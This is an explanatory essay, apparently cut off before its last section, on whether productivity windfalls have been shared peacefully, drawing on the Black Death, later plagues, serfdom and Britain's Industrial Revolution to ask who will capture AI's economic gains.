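# Do productivity windfalls get shared without violent shocks, and what does the record imply for AI?

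## What it means for a gain in productivity to be shared

A productivity windfall is a large gain in output or income that comes from a new technology or a discovered resource, rather than from its recipients working or saving more. Steam power gave Britain one, and North Sea oil gave Norway another. Some windfalls have raised living standards across a country, while others have mostly enriched a few owners or a ruling family. Can a society share a windfall widely in peace, or does that take war, revolution, plague or the fear of them? In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality*, the historian Walter Scheidel (2017) argues that no large fall in inequality has happened without one of these.

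People now ask this about artificial intelligence (AI) because it could be a very large windfall with very few owners. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, described two possible outcomes. Competition could turn AI into a cheap commodity that small firms use as easily as large ones, or a handful of AI firms could dominate, with the returns going mainly to their owners. The bottom half of American households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth and the top tenth hold 59%, so a gain that goes to owners reaches few people. Wages spread income more widely, because nearly everyone has labour to sell and no one can accumulate more than one person's worth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) concludes that if machines came to do all the work and wages shrank as a share of income,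 inequality would rise by default.

In the second quarter of 2026, American output grew 1.7% while hours worked grew only 0.3%, yet pay after inflation was flat or slightly down (Roytburg, 2026, *'I don't think there's a floor'*). Gregory Daco, an economist Roytburg interviewed, credits the productivity gains mostly to older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending rather than to AI. If AI does bring a windfall, it will arrive in an economy where recent productivity gains have not been raising real pay.

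### Violence, fear and bargaining

Scheidel lists four kinds of violent shock: mass-mobilisation war, revolution, state collapse and lethal pandemics. Most wars had no systematic effect on who owned what, and peasant revolts usually failed. To level incomes, a war had to draw in the people and resources of a whole society, as the two world wars did.

Fear of violence is harder to classify. A credible threat is a real prospect of revolution or serious disorder that leads those in power to concede before violence happens. Rasmussen and Knutsen's *Reforming to Survive* argues that a threat is credible when the opposition has the means to mount a challenge and an ideology that allows for revolution, and the elite receives clear signals of both. Norway after 1917 is an example. It had stayed neutral in the First World War, so mass mobilisation does not explain the concessions that followed. Radicals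 took over the Labour Party and in 1919 brought it into the Comintern, Moscow's international organisation of revolutionary parties. Soldiers and workers formed councils. Politicians and employers who had fought the eight-hour day until 1917 now let it through with little or no opposition. In 1923 the Conservative minister of social affairs defended old-age pensions as "policy aimed at the preservation of society".

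By 1924 the fear of revolution had gone. Norway kept the reforms it had already enacted, but those that politicians had only promised never came into force. This timing suggests that fear had driven the reforms. Norway is a favourable case, which Rasmussen and Knutsen picked partly because they could read the archives. They also compared countries, using Trotsky's January 1919 invitations to radical labour groups as a sign of where revolution looked possible. Countries whose groups were invited were more likely to cut working hours and pass generous social policies. The invitations were not random, and socialist parties were entering European governments in the same years, so the comparison supports the argument but doesn't prove it.

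Norway's eight-hour day belongs in a separate column for reforms made in fear. Norway had no revolution, so calling the reform violent would be odd, but calling it peaceful would leave out the revolution in Russia that frightened Norway's elite.

A government's fear of revolt can also lead to taxes that an elected parliament passes much later, in calm years. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) models a rich elite ruling a poor majority. In any period there is a probability *q* that the poor could profitably revolt. When that happens, the elite can tax itself and give the poor the money, but the poor know it will stop once the danger is over. If *q* is high, dangerous periods return often enough that the poor accept the transfers. If *q* falls below a threshold, even the highest workable tax is too little, because the poor expect to receive the money only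 briefly. The elite then has to give them the vote, which in the model it cannot take back, so the majority sets the tax in calm years as well.

The fear can also come from abroad. Democratic Audit UK's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* recounts that after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, democratic reforms followed in Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Scheidel similarly argues that the world wars and the existence of communist rivals changed policy even in bystander countries, so it is hard to say what happened independently of them after 1945.

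Sharing is peaceful when it happens through markets, bargaining, votes or law, with neither a violent shock nor a credible threat of one behind it. Strikes count as peaceful, since workers who refuse to sell their labour are bargaining over its price. The distinction is harder to draw in a case like Norway's, where waves of strikes were part of why the elite expected a revolution.

### Four channels, and one machine

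People who do not own the source of a productivity gain can still benefit from it through lower prices, higher wages, taxes and public spending, or wider ownership. Suppose a manufacturer installs a machine that cuts its yearly costs by 400. Its competitors are buying similar machines, so it lowers its prices to keep its customers, which passes 200 of the savings to them. Its workers bargain for another 50 in wages. That leaves 150 in extra profit, of which the state takes 30 in tax and the owners keep 120.

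Without competitors, the firm would have no reason to cut prices. If wages and the 20% tax rate stayed the same, the gain would be split very differently.

| Who receives it | With competitors | Without competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers, through lower prices | 200 | 0 |
| Workers, through higher wages | 50 | 50 |
| The public, through tax on profits | 30 | 70 |
| Owners | 120 | 280 |
| Total | 400 | 400 |

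With the same machine, people other than the owners receive 70% of the gain if there is competition and 30% if there isn't. Wider ownership divides the owners' share among more people. If a public fund held a quarter of the firm's shares, it would receive 30 of the owners' 120. Several well-known proposals for AI would instead redistribute the money afterwards. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* discusses two of them, a universal basic income, which is unconditional cash for every citizen, and a "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would pledge part of their profits if they captured too large a share of the economy.

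The table doesn't show where the 400 came from. If it was the pay of workers the machine replaced, and they find no other work, their loss equals everyone else's gain and the country produces no more than before. Society gains only when they start producing something else, and some may never earn their old wage again. In the model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI increases total output, raising the pay of workers whose skills complement it but lowering the pay of those it can replace. Because output grows, a tax on the winners can leave everybody better off. The model assumes that people supply the same amount of labour whatever the tax, so it may understate the cost of redistribution.

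How much of the gain flows through each channel depends on more than the technology. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points to competition, workers' bargaining power, who owns the system and its data, and whether AI helps with a task or takes it over. One of Marciniak's examples is a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15% more problems an hour with an AI assistant. Their employer could respond by raising pay, shortening hours, taking on more business, or cutting staff and keeping the savings.

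### Two meanings of "shared"

Imagine a country with nine workers who earn 10 each and one owner who receives 60 in profit. Then a new machine raises total income from 150 to 200, and each worker's pay rises to 12. In a different history, a war destroys much of the owner's property, and everyone ends up poorer.

| | Each worker | Owner | Total | Labour share | Top 10% share | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
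| At the start | 10 | 60 | 150 | 60% | 40% | 0.30 |
| After the machine | 12 | 92 | 200 | 54% | 46% | 0.36 |
| After the war | 8 | 28 | 100 | 72% | 28% | 0.18 |

A gain can be called "shared" if people become better off, or if they keep their share of total income. A windfall can easily pass the first test and fail the second, as the machine did. Each worker is 20% richer, but the owner is 53% richer, so the workers' share of total income has fallen. To keep their share, they would have needed about 13.3 each. The second test is not enough by itself, because the war cut inequality sharply but left the workers worse off than either alternative.

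The United States since 1980 is a real example of the machine. *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* (McGeever, 2026) cites Economic Policy Institute figures showing that productivity rose by more than 90% between 1980 and 2025, while hourly pay rose by only 33%.

Whether a gain counts as shared also depends on when it is judged. In Britain's early industrial decades, output per worker rose while real wages stagnated, and wages kept pace with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century, according to *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), which summarises the work of the historian Robert Allen. An observer in 1840 could have correctly concluded that workers had not shared in the windfall, and another in 1900 that they had.

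These arguments rely mostly on four measures, each of which leaves something out. The real wage is pay adjusted for consumer prices, so it captures gains that reach workers through either higher pay or lower prices. It excludes people without jobs, as well as the value of schools, hospitals and cash benefits. The average real wage can also rise because of a few very high earners.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) defines the labour share as the percentage of output that goes to workers as compensation; the capital share is the part that goes to owners of productive assets. An executive's salary counts as labour and a pensioner's dividend counts as capital, so a falling labour share need not mean rising inequality if enough people own shares. The figure also depends on which measures of pay and income are used. For American businesses outside farming, the labour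 share fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), and then to 52.8% in the second quarter. The Commerce Department instead compares pay and benefits with the income of the whole economy, and its figure for the third quarter was 49.6%, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Because the two measures differ, comparing the last two figures would wrongly suggest that the labour share had collapsed.

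The Gini coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has everything. It equals half the average income gap between two people drawn at random, divided by the mean income. In the ten-person country at the start, the average gap is 9 and the mean is 15, so the Gini is 0.30. Acemoglu and Robinson cite estimates for England and Wales of 0.400 in 1823, 0.627 in 1871 and 0.443 in 1901. If every income doubled, the Gini would stay the same, although the gap in money between rich and poor would double. Very differently shaped distributions can have the same Gini, and the result depends heavily on whether researchers measure income before or after taxes and benefits. According to *Equal by Catastrophe*, a review of Scheidel's book in Inference, Scheidel thinks that true inequality is worse than the coefficient suggests.

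The top share is the fraction of total income or wealth held by the richest 10% or 1%. It is easy to understand and measures concentration directly, but it doesn't show how the rest is divided. A tax that moved money from the middle class to the poor would leave it unchanged.

### Gains that rivals can copy, and gains that they cannot

The machine in the example lowered prices because competitors could buy one too. The first firms to use a new technology typically earn high profits, which shrink as others imitate them and prices fall. Something similar happened with software in the 1990s. As Roytburg describes it, a few leading companies took the early gains, then cheaper software spread through the economy and wages rose.

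An oil field sits in one place and usually has one legal owner, often a state. If it produces a barrel for $20 and the world price is $70, the owner collects $50 of what economists call rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. No competitor can copy the field and undercut the owner. The country's citizens don't automatically get cheaper fuel either, because the owner can sell abroad at the world price. Wages spread little of the money because an oil field needs few workers for the income it brings in. The remaining ways to share the gain are taxes, public spending and ownership, so whoever controls the state largely decides who benefits.

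AI has features of both. Smaller models, falling running costs and models that anyone can download make it easier to copy, as Marciniak notes, while dependence on advanced chips and giant cloud companies makes it harder. Graylin (2026) argues in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* that even the first laboratory to build artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, will not capture the fortune it seeks. Barr is less sure, partly because AI can speed up the development of better AI, which could give the leading firms a larger advantage than earlier computer companies had.

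### The choice of cases

The historical evidence runs from the Black Death to South Korea's profits from AI memory chips in 2025 and 2026. Unlike the other cases, the Black Death was a violent shock and brought no new technology or resource. It belongs in the comparison because it is a classic example of a catastrophe raising wages.

The other cases differ in who owned the source of the gain, who governed, and whether the owners needed workers. British mill owners needed thousands of workers, few of whom could vote at first. Swedish industrialists also needed workers, but for most of the twentieth century they dealt with strong unions and an elected government. Norway and the Gulf monarchies both found oil, which takes few workers to produce, but they had very different governments. The oil comparison is especially useful for AI because it comes closest to showing what happens to the public's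 share when owners can do without most people's labour.

The cases were chosen for variety rather than at random, so the number that turn out to be peaceful does not indicate how often windfalls end peacefully. A single clear case of wide sharing without violence or fear would be enough to show that it can happen.

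## The Black Death and the claim that only catastrophe reduces inequality

Medieval Europe had productivity windfalls too. Farmers adopted heavier ploughs and better harnesses, and watermills and windmills replaced grinding by hand. In their book *Power and Progress*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that lords and the Church took nearly all of the gains and spent much of the money on cathedrals. British peasants were no wealthier in 1300 than in 1100, according to MIT News (2023), and life expectancy was around 25 years.

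The owner of a medieval mill could keep the gains from it. Mills were expensive, so lords and monasteries built most of them, and these owners used their legal powers to keep rivals out. Mills Archive's *Medieval mills and milling* recounts that in 1191 a dean named Herbert built a windmill on church land without asking Samson, the abbot of Bury St Edmunds, and Samson ordered it destroyed. Tenants with nowhere else to grind their corn had to pay the owner's price, however much labour the mill saved.

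The same powers may partly explain why the mills existed. *Mills, cranes, and the great divergence* compares western Europe with the Middle East from the ninth to the sixteenth century. Mills became more common in Europe and rarer in the Middle East, and differences in lordship and the security of property explain this better than religion, geography or technical knowledge.

Not everyone accepts that lords took so much. *Institutions* calls it a "popular misconception" that a small, violent upper class left pre-industrial peasants with bare subsistence. The surplus may also have been smaller than the cathedrals suggest. Holt's *The Medieval Mill* points out that human and animal muscle still did almost all medieval work. English farm output per person rose by only an estimated 15% between 1100 and 1300. The population roughly doubled over the same two centuries, and the greater need for land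 and work could have kept peasants poor whatever the lords did.

If wages were low because workers were plentiful, they should rise sharply when half the workers die, but if they were low because lords could dictate terms, they might not move at all. The plague that reached Europe in 1347 makes it possible to compare the two explanations.

### How strong Scheidel's claim is

The plague is also one of the main cases behind Scheidel's thesis in *The Great Leveler*. Each of the four violent shocks is supposed to reduce inequality in its own way. Mass-mobilisation war destroys the property of the rich, and governments pay for it with heavy taxes and inflation that erodes savings. Revolutionaries seize property and redistribute or collectivise it. When a state collapses, everybody suffers, but the rich lose more because much of their wealth depended on political office or connections to officeholders.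 A pandemic kills workers but leaves land and buildings intact, which makes labour more expensive and land cheaper.

Scheidel has stated the claim with varying strength. In Stanford University's *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality*, he said it is "almost universally true" that redistribution has needed violence. A magazine version, excerpted in History News Network's *What Tames Inequality?*, drops the "almost" and says that only violent shocks could narrow the gap. In his book, in a passage quoted by Hoyer (2018) in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, he writes that the reductions that followed violent shocks "invariably dwarfed" any that came about peacefully.

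One peaceful fall in inequality would refute the magazine version, but the book's version allows any number of small ones. Scheidel accepts that Latin America in the early 2000s may be such a case. Hoyer adds several Latin American countries in the 1950s and 1960s, and Portugal, where inequality fell sharply during a world war that the country largely escaped. In his book, Scheidel writes only that the reasons for Portugal's fall "remain to be explained".

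In every version of Scheidel's thesis, violence is necessary for a large fall in inequality but doesn't guarantee one. The thesis is about the gap between rich and poor, not how well the poor live. So even if Scheidel is right, a windfall can still be shared peacefully in the sense that most people gain from it, but ordinary people can't win a much larger share of the total without violence.

### From deaths to wages to land

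The Black Death killed up to 50 million people in Europe and the Mediterranean between 1347 and 1352, about half the population. Alfani, in *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times*, uses a simple model to show what this should have done to incomes. Output *Y* depends on land *R*, labour *L* and technology *A*:

*Y* = *A* *R*^α *L*^β, with α + β = 1.

If land and labour each earn what one more unit of them would add to output, the rent on a piece of land is *r* = α*Y*/*R* and the wage is *w* = β*Y*/*L*. Dividing one by the other gives

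*r*/*w* = (α/β) × (*L*/*R*).

The plague halved labor, *L*, and left the amount of land, *R*, unchanged, so the ratio of rent to wages should have halved. If α and β are both one half, the wage rises by 41%, and rent per acre and total output both fall by 29%.

This is not enough to make a society more equal. Suppose half the landowners also die, and each survivor ends up with two estates. Rent per acre falls by 29%, but each owner has twice as many acres, so an owner's income rises by 41%, the same as a worker's. The gap closes only if the dead owners' land is divided among more people.

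After the Black Death, property became more evenly distributed. Most of Europe had partible inheritance, in which heirs divided an estate between them, so large holdings broke up. Many people inherited fields they could not work themselves and could no longer afford to hire others to work. They sold, and with so much property on the market at once, prices favoured buyers. Labourers with higher wages could now afford some of it, in some cases for the first time. Income from land then became more evenly spread too, which helped more people to save and buy.

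The English evidence fits this account. Scheidel, quoted by Alfani, estimates that landlords' incomes from land fell by 20% to 30% in the first half of the fifteenth century alone. A law of 1363 let everyone except the lowest manual labourers wear fur, though it limited the lower ranks to rabbit and cat, a restriction people soon ignored.

### What the tax registers show

Alfani and his collaborators measured the change with property tax registers, called *estimi* in Italy. They calculated a Gini for the taxable wealth of each town or village, then combined samples of communities into regional estimates. For the years before unification in 1861, the Italian series averages four states: the Sabaudian State in the north-west, Florence, Venice and the Kingdom of Naples, represented by Apulia. *Inequality in history* (Alfani 2024) reports that the wealth Gini in this series fell from just over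 0.7 around 1300 to about 0.62 or 0.63 in the decades after the plague, though individual places varied a great deal.

| Place | Wealth Gini before | Wealth Gini after |
|---|---|---|
| Prato, Tuscany | 0.703 (1325) | 0.487 (1356) |
| Santa Maria Impruneta, Tuscany | 0.556 (1330) | 0.357 (1350) |
| Toulouse, France | 0.752 (1335) | 0.606 (1398) |
| Albi, France | 0.637 (1343) | 0.628 (1357) |
| Esslingen, Germany | 0.755 (about 1350) | 0.657 (1400) |

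The two Tuscan falls in inequality are the most convincing, because they are large and the later register in each place dates from within a decade of the plague's arrival. Toulouse's registers are 63 years apart, and much else happened in between. In Albi, where the registers are only 14 years apart, inequality hardly changed. The evidence from before 1347 is thin and geographically uneven, according to Cristoferi's *Socio-economic inequalities during the conjuncture of the fourteenth century*, so the starting level of inequality is less certain than the later ones.

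There is less evidence on incomes. One estimate puts England's income Gini at 0.33 in 1290 and about the same in 1381. Another puts the 1290 figure at 0.367, which would mean that inequality fell. The better evidence comes from unskilled workers' real wages, which rose across much of Europe and in Cairo.

Spain was an exception, and income inequality seems to have risen there for about four decades after the plague. It already had few people and plenty of land before the plague, so the deaths relieved no crowding and damaged a growing economy of towns and trade.

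Even where inequality fell, the fall did not last. Prato's Gini was back up to 0.743 by 1402, although it later settled below its old level. In Piedmont, in north-western Italy, wealth inequality kept falling until the mid-fifteenth century, then rose until at least 1800. *Economic Inequality in Preindustrial Times* finds that income and wealth inequality rose almost everywhere in Europe between about 1300 and 1800, except in the century or so after the Black Death.

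### The plague of 1630

Inequality fell after the Black Death but kept rising after the plague of 1630, which killed about 35% of the people of northern Italy, so mass death alone is not enough to reduce it. Alfani compared five cities that caught the plague in 1630 with Cherasco, a nearby town that escaped it, and found no visible difference in their trends. Inequality fell in only one of the five, Bergamo, from 0.723 in 1610 to 0.715 in 1640. Bergamo had lost a smaller proportion of its people than Padua or Verona, where more than 60% died.

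Six towns are a small sample, and registers decades apart could miss a brief fall in inequality. In Ivrea, where the records are unusually good, inequality fell when the plague struck but had risen above its pre-plague level by 1632.

One reason is that rich families had learned from the earlier plagues. They used a legal arrangement called the *fideicommissum*, or entail, to pass most of their property undivided from one generation to the next. Entails were rare in Tuscany before the Black Death and common by the second half of the fifteenth century. The law still provided for dividing estates among heirs, but the largest fortunes no longer broke up when their owners died, and much less land came up for sale.

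Wages did not rise either, even in Milan, where the plague killed 46% of the inhabitants. There were fewer workers, but employers also wanted fewer. The plague had killed skilled craftsmen and the merchants who organised production, and it had largely spared competitors in northern Europe, who were already taking over Italy's markets. Many Italian investors left manufacturing and bought land instead. Alfani calls much of this reconstruction hypothetical, but it would explain why the shortage of workers did so little for the survivors.

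Germany also suffered from plague in the same years, but inequality fell there. Its wealth Gini went from just under 0.68 around 1600 to about 0.62 in 1650 and 0.59 in 1700. Germany was also the main battlefield of the Thirty Years' War. Alfani and his colleagues compared it with the Sabaudian State, which had a similar plague but little fighting on its own territory, and attributed most of the German fall to the war. This supports Scheidel's claim that war reduces inequality but weakens the case that plague does. But the Thirty Years' War is the only medieval or early modern war known to have reduced inequality. Other wars tended to increase it, because the taxes that paid for them fell most heavily on the poor.

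### Wage laws in England, serfdom in the east

Landowners in 1350 had no entails ready, but many had the law on their side. England's Statute of Labourers of 1351 was meant to hold pay at its customary level, and it threatened workers who left their employers with prison. It failed because lords who obeyed it lost workers to neighbours who paid more. In 1376 the House of Commons complained that servants who were offered the legal wage left and found better-paid work at once. Employers "had to compete for workers instead of dictating terms", as Tribune's *How the Black Death Changed the World* (2020) puts it. On the Continent, authorities that had issued similar decrees soon had to repeal them.

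English peasants also rebelled, in 1381, and demanded an end to serfdom, which tied them to a lord's estate and made them work for him unpaid. Richard II agreed, but once he had gathered an army he broke his promise and had many of the rebels killed. Serfdom still faded away over the following generations. Fear of another revolt may have made some lords readier to bargain, but the rebels did not end serfdom by force.

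East of the Elbe, by contrast, lords responded to the shortage of workers by restricting peasants' right to move, taking over their land and demanding more unpaid labour, as Macmillan's *The Return of Serfdom in the East* describes. By the seventeenth century, most eastern peasants could no longer own land independently.

In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar argued that the shortage had caused this. When land is plentiful and workers are few, a free worker can command a high wage, so a lord has more to gain by forcing him to stay. The historian Robert Brenner objected that western Europe had lost a similar share of its people, yet serfdom had declined there. A later model by Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, summarised in *Contagious Coercion* (2023), allows for both outcomes. Scarcity makes forced labour more valuable to the lord, but it also raises what a worker could earn by leaving for a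 town, so the outcome depends on whether there are towns worth leaving for.

German cities fit this model well. Eastern and western cities had developed in similar ways before the plague. Dittmar and Bosshart's *Pandemic Shock and Economic Divergence* finds that construction and manufacturing in the east then fell by a third relative to earlier trends and to the west, while self-government advanced only in western cities. Eastern serfs who ran away would therefore have had fewer good places to go.

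Peters (2023), in *Government finance and imposition of serfdom after the Black Death*, argues that rulers mattered too, because serfdom was against their interests and nobles could impose it only where the ruler depended on them for money. Using data from the fourteenth to the eighteenth century, Peters finds that serfdom took hold and tightened where rulers had few other ways to finance the state.

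So both explanations of medieval poverty were partly right. In much of the west, wages rose once workers were scarce, which suggests that their numbers had been holding pay down. In the east, similar losses left peasants less free, because lords had the power to stop them from taking better offers. Italian workers after 1630 did not gain from scarcity either, because they lacked other employers who wanted them. Scarce labour raised wages only where workers were free to leave one employer and could find another.

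Mexico after the Spanish conquest had the most extreme labour shortage. Epidemics may have killed more than 80% of the people in its most crowded regions, yet real wages stagnated throughout the sixteenth century. Scheidel attributes the stagnation to forced labour. Wages began to rise only in the early seventeenth century, when the colony's labour market became somewhat freer.

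## Britain's Industrial Revolution, 1770 to 1914

English workers after 1770 were free to change employers, unlike eastern serfs or Mexican labourers, and new machines let them produce far more. Yet their pay hardly rose for about sixty years. Allen (2009) named this period *Engels' pause*, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in 1845. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the average real wage by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

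Nobody kept national accounts in 1780, so Allen pieced them together from other historians' work. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley had estimated output for a few years between 1760 and 1860, and Allen interpolated the rest. For wages, he took Charles Feinstein's series for manual workers' earnings, adjusted it for the cost of living, and added 14% so that the average would also cover salaried and self-employed people. He had no direct record of profits, so he calculated them as what remained of national income after wages and land rents. Any error in output or wages therefore also distorts profits.

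By this method, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% by the middle of the nineteenth. The share going to profits rose from 20% to over 40%, and the yearly return on capital doubled from about 10% to over 20%.

### Why profits rose first

Allen's explanation is that capital was scarce. An invention that lets one worker do the work of two has much the same effect as doubling the workforce, because it leaves more labour for each mill, engine and house. How much this helps the owners of capital depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labour in production. The two are mainly substitutes when it is above 1 and mainly complements when it is below 1. Allen estimates it at about 0.2 in 1810. Factories needed workers and workers moving to towns needed housing, so capital and labour were of little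 use without each other, and the owners of capital, which was scarcer, took a larger share of income.

Those owners also did nearly all the saving. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, while Allen estimates that capitalists saved 19.6% of profits and landowners 13.8% of rents. If φ_K and φ_T are the shares of national income going to profits and rents, the share invested is

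*I*/*Y* = 0.196 φ_K + 0.138 φ_T.

In Allen's figures, profits rose from 24.0% of national income around 1790 to 42.1% around 1850, while rents fell from 19.8% to 10.5%. Together these changes raised the investment rate from 7.4% to 9.7%. In his account, profits earned while wages lagged behind productivity funded the extra investment. This gradually ended the shortage of capital, and wages began to rise in line with productivity.

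Allen gave his model the income shares for 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the changes in between. When he reran it with a constant population, the pause in wage growth disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip and house so many new workers. This suggests that population growth mattered a great deal, but it cannot have been the only cause, because the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly.

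### The handloom weavers

Some very large losses don't show up in the national average. Cotton is spun into yarn and then woven into cloth, and inventors mechanised spinning first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Weavers still worked by hand, mostly at home, and the cheap yarn put them in high demand. In the best years, between 1780 and 1800, a weaver reportedly earned 40 shillings (480 pence) for a four-day week.

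Then came the power loom. Britain had about 2,400 of them in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833.

| Cotton workers | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Weekly pay of handloom weavers | 240 pence | 99 pence |
| Number of factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Weekly pay of factory workers | 121 pence | 124 pence |
| Average weekly pay of both groups | 200 pence | 108 pence |

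After inflation, weavers' pay more than halved in these fourteen years, and factory workers' pay fell by about 10%. Much of the evidence on weavers' living standards comes from parliamentary inquiries that the weavers had petitioned for, so they had a reason to exaggerate. But observers with no sympathy for them described the same collapse.

The number of weavers grew even as their pay fell, because weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and Lancashire had little other work. The new weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820. Some weavers also refused factory work because they would lose control over their hours. Those who did enter the mills found that local owners had informally agreed not to hire anyone who had quit a neighbouring employer. English landowners had failed to enforce a similar rule after the Black Death, when they were desperate for workers, but the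 mill owners had plenty to choose from.

Falling cloth prices did not compensate the weavers, since clothing was a small part of what a working family bought. Competition among manufacturers passed on the productivity gains through lower prices, but foreign customers received a good part of them. Cotton goods made up 42% of British exports by 1814–1816, and the price of Britain's exports relative to its imports fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840.

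### New tasks and workers' power

The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he published a chapter retracting this view. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' troubles probably changed his mind, though no document proves it.

Ricardo's earlier view did not distinguish average productivity from marginal productivity. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers. Wages depend more on marginal productivity, the output that one more worker would add. Suppose one person can mind all the machines in a workshop. That person's output may be enormous, but a second minder would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to offer higher wages to attract one.

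Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages only if it also creates other work, either by giving people new tasks or by expanding an industry so that complementary trades hire more. Mechanised spinning created work for weavers. The power loom did not create similar work in spinning, because machines already did most of the spinning. Railways and heavy industry later created new tasks for drivers, repairers, designers and clerks, but such tasks became widespread only after about 1850.

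Their other condition is that workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. Before 1832 fewer than 10% of British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

The weavers are strong evidence for the first condition. A union probably could not have kept up the price of hand-woven cloth for long against machines that worked several times faster. Factory workers are a better test of whether power mattered, because their real pay barely rose between about 1820 and 1850 even though their industry was thriving. But the ready supply of cheap labour from hundreds of thousands of impoverished weavers could also explain why factory pay rose so little. New tasks and workers' rights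 both spread in the second half of the century, so the British record alone cannot show how much each contributed.

### Was there really a pause?

Historians disagree about how much wages rose, mainly because they use different records of pay and prices. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) compares the main estimates for 1780 to 1840.

| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
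|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's pay with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts also calculates that output per worker rose by 39% over these years, rather than Allen's 46%. If Gregory Clark is right about wages, they grew faster than output per worker. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, obtained their higher figure from payments to workers hired by the year, which avoids having to guess how many days a day-labourer worked. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either alternative to Feinstein's pay data. Allen objects to parts of Clark's price index and adds that even Clark's series contains a pause, though a milder one.

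In his own criticism, Crafts keeps Allen's wage series rather than using the more optimistic wage data, but he uses newer estimates of output. These put productivity growth at only 0.31% a year between 1800 and 1830, about half of Allen's 0.63%. Real wages grew by 0.15% a year, so workers gained little, but productivity grew too slowly for them to have gained much. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points to annual productivity growth in those decades, because few industries used it and early engines burned too much coal.

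Crafts also disputes that labour's share fell. Calculating that share requires comparing pay with the prices of what workers produce, but Allen had only the prices of what they bought. The difference was large because cotton cloth became much cheaper while food did not, so a mill worker's wage could buy more of the mill's cloth without buying more bread. With the corrected prices, labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Crafts calls the growth in profits a redistribution "between vieux riche and nouveau riche". Profits rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, almost entirely at the expense of land rents, which fell from 21.8% to 8.5%.

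ITIF, an American think tank that favours faster innovation, goes further in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, arguing that critics of AI exaggerate the pause in wage growth. It cites slow productivity growth, bad harvests and the debts Britain was still paying after the Napoleonic Wars. These are good reasons to doubt that machines alone caused low living standards, but they do not show that wages rose much. In Crafts's series, which has the same slow productivity growth that ITIF cites, real wages rose by less than 5% between 1800 and 1830.

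Population growth is another reason to be cautious about blaming machines for slow wage growth. It accelerated from about 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13% between 1770 and 1820, which put downward pressure on wages, the opposite of the Black Death's effect. Crafts estimates that growth on this scale would have cut real wages by about 25% in earlier centuries, so even a small rise was good by past standards.

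The case that ordinary living standards stagnated for a long time is still fairly strong, and the weavers' losses are undisputed. Allen's claim that owners gained at the expense of workers in general is much less secure.

### What ended it

Capital was becoming less scarce by the 1830s. In Allen's accounts, growing capital per worker added 0.13 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and 0.37 points between 1830 and 1860. Steam also began to matter, adding about 0.4 points a year by 1850–1870 in Crafts's estimates. New occupations had appeared earlier. Lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

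Food became cheaper, especially after 1870, when railways and steamships brought American grain to Europe. Allen doubts that this was decisive, since his model leaves out foreign trade and still produces rising wages after 1870. But the model fits less well after 1860, and cheap grain and emigration to America and Australia both favoured British workers over landowners.

Politics helped bring about some of these changes. In 1846, long before American grain arrived in large quantities, Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had taxed imported grain to protect landowners. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and provided for inspectors to enforce the rule. An 1847 act limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours of work a day. Parliament lifted its ban on unions in 1824, but they gained secure legal protection only with the Trade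 Union Act of 1871 and another law in 1875.

Workers' political power probably did not start the rise in wages. In Allen's series, real wages grew by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, when few workers could vote and strikers still risked prosecution. Power may have mattered more afterwards. Between 1860 and 1900 real wages grew by 1.61% a year and output per worker by only 1.03%, so wages were catching up with output. Inequality also peaked in 1871 and fell steeply by 1901, according to the Gini estimates that Acemoglu and Robinson cite. But unions, wider voting rights, cheap grain and emigration all arrived within a few decades, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

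### Why the elite gave up votes

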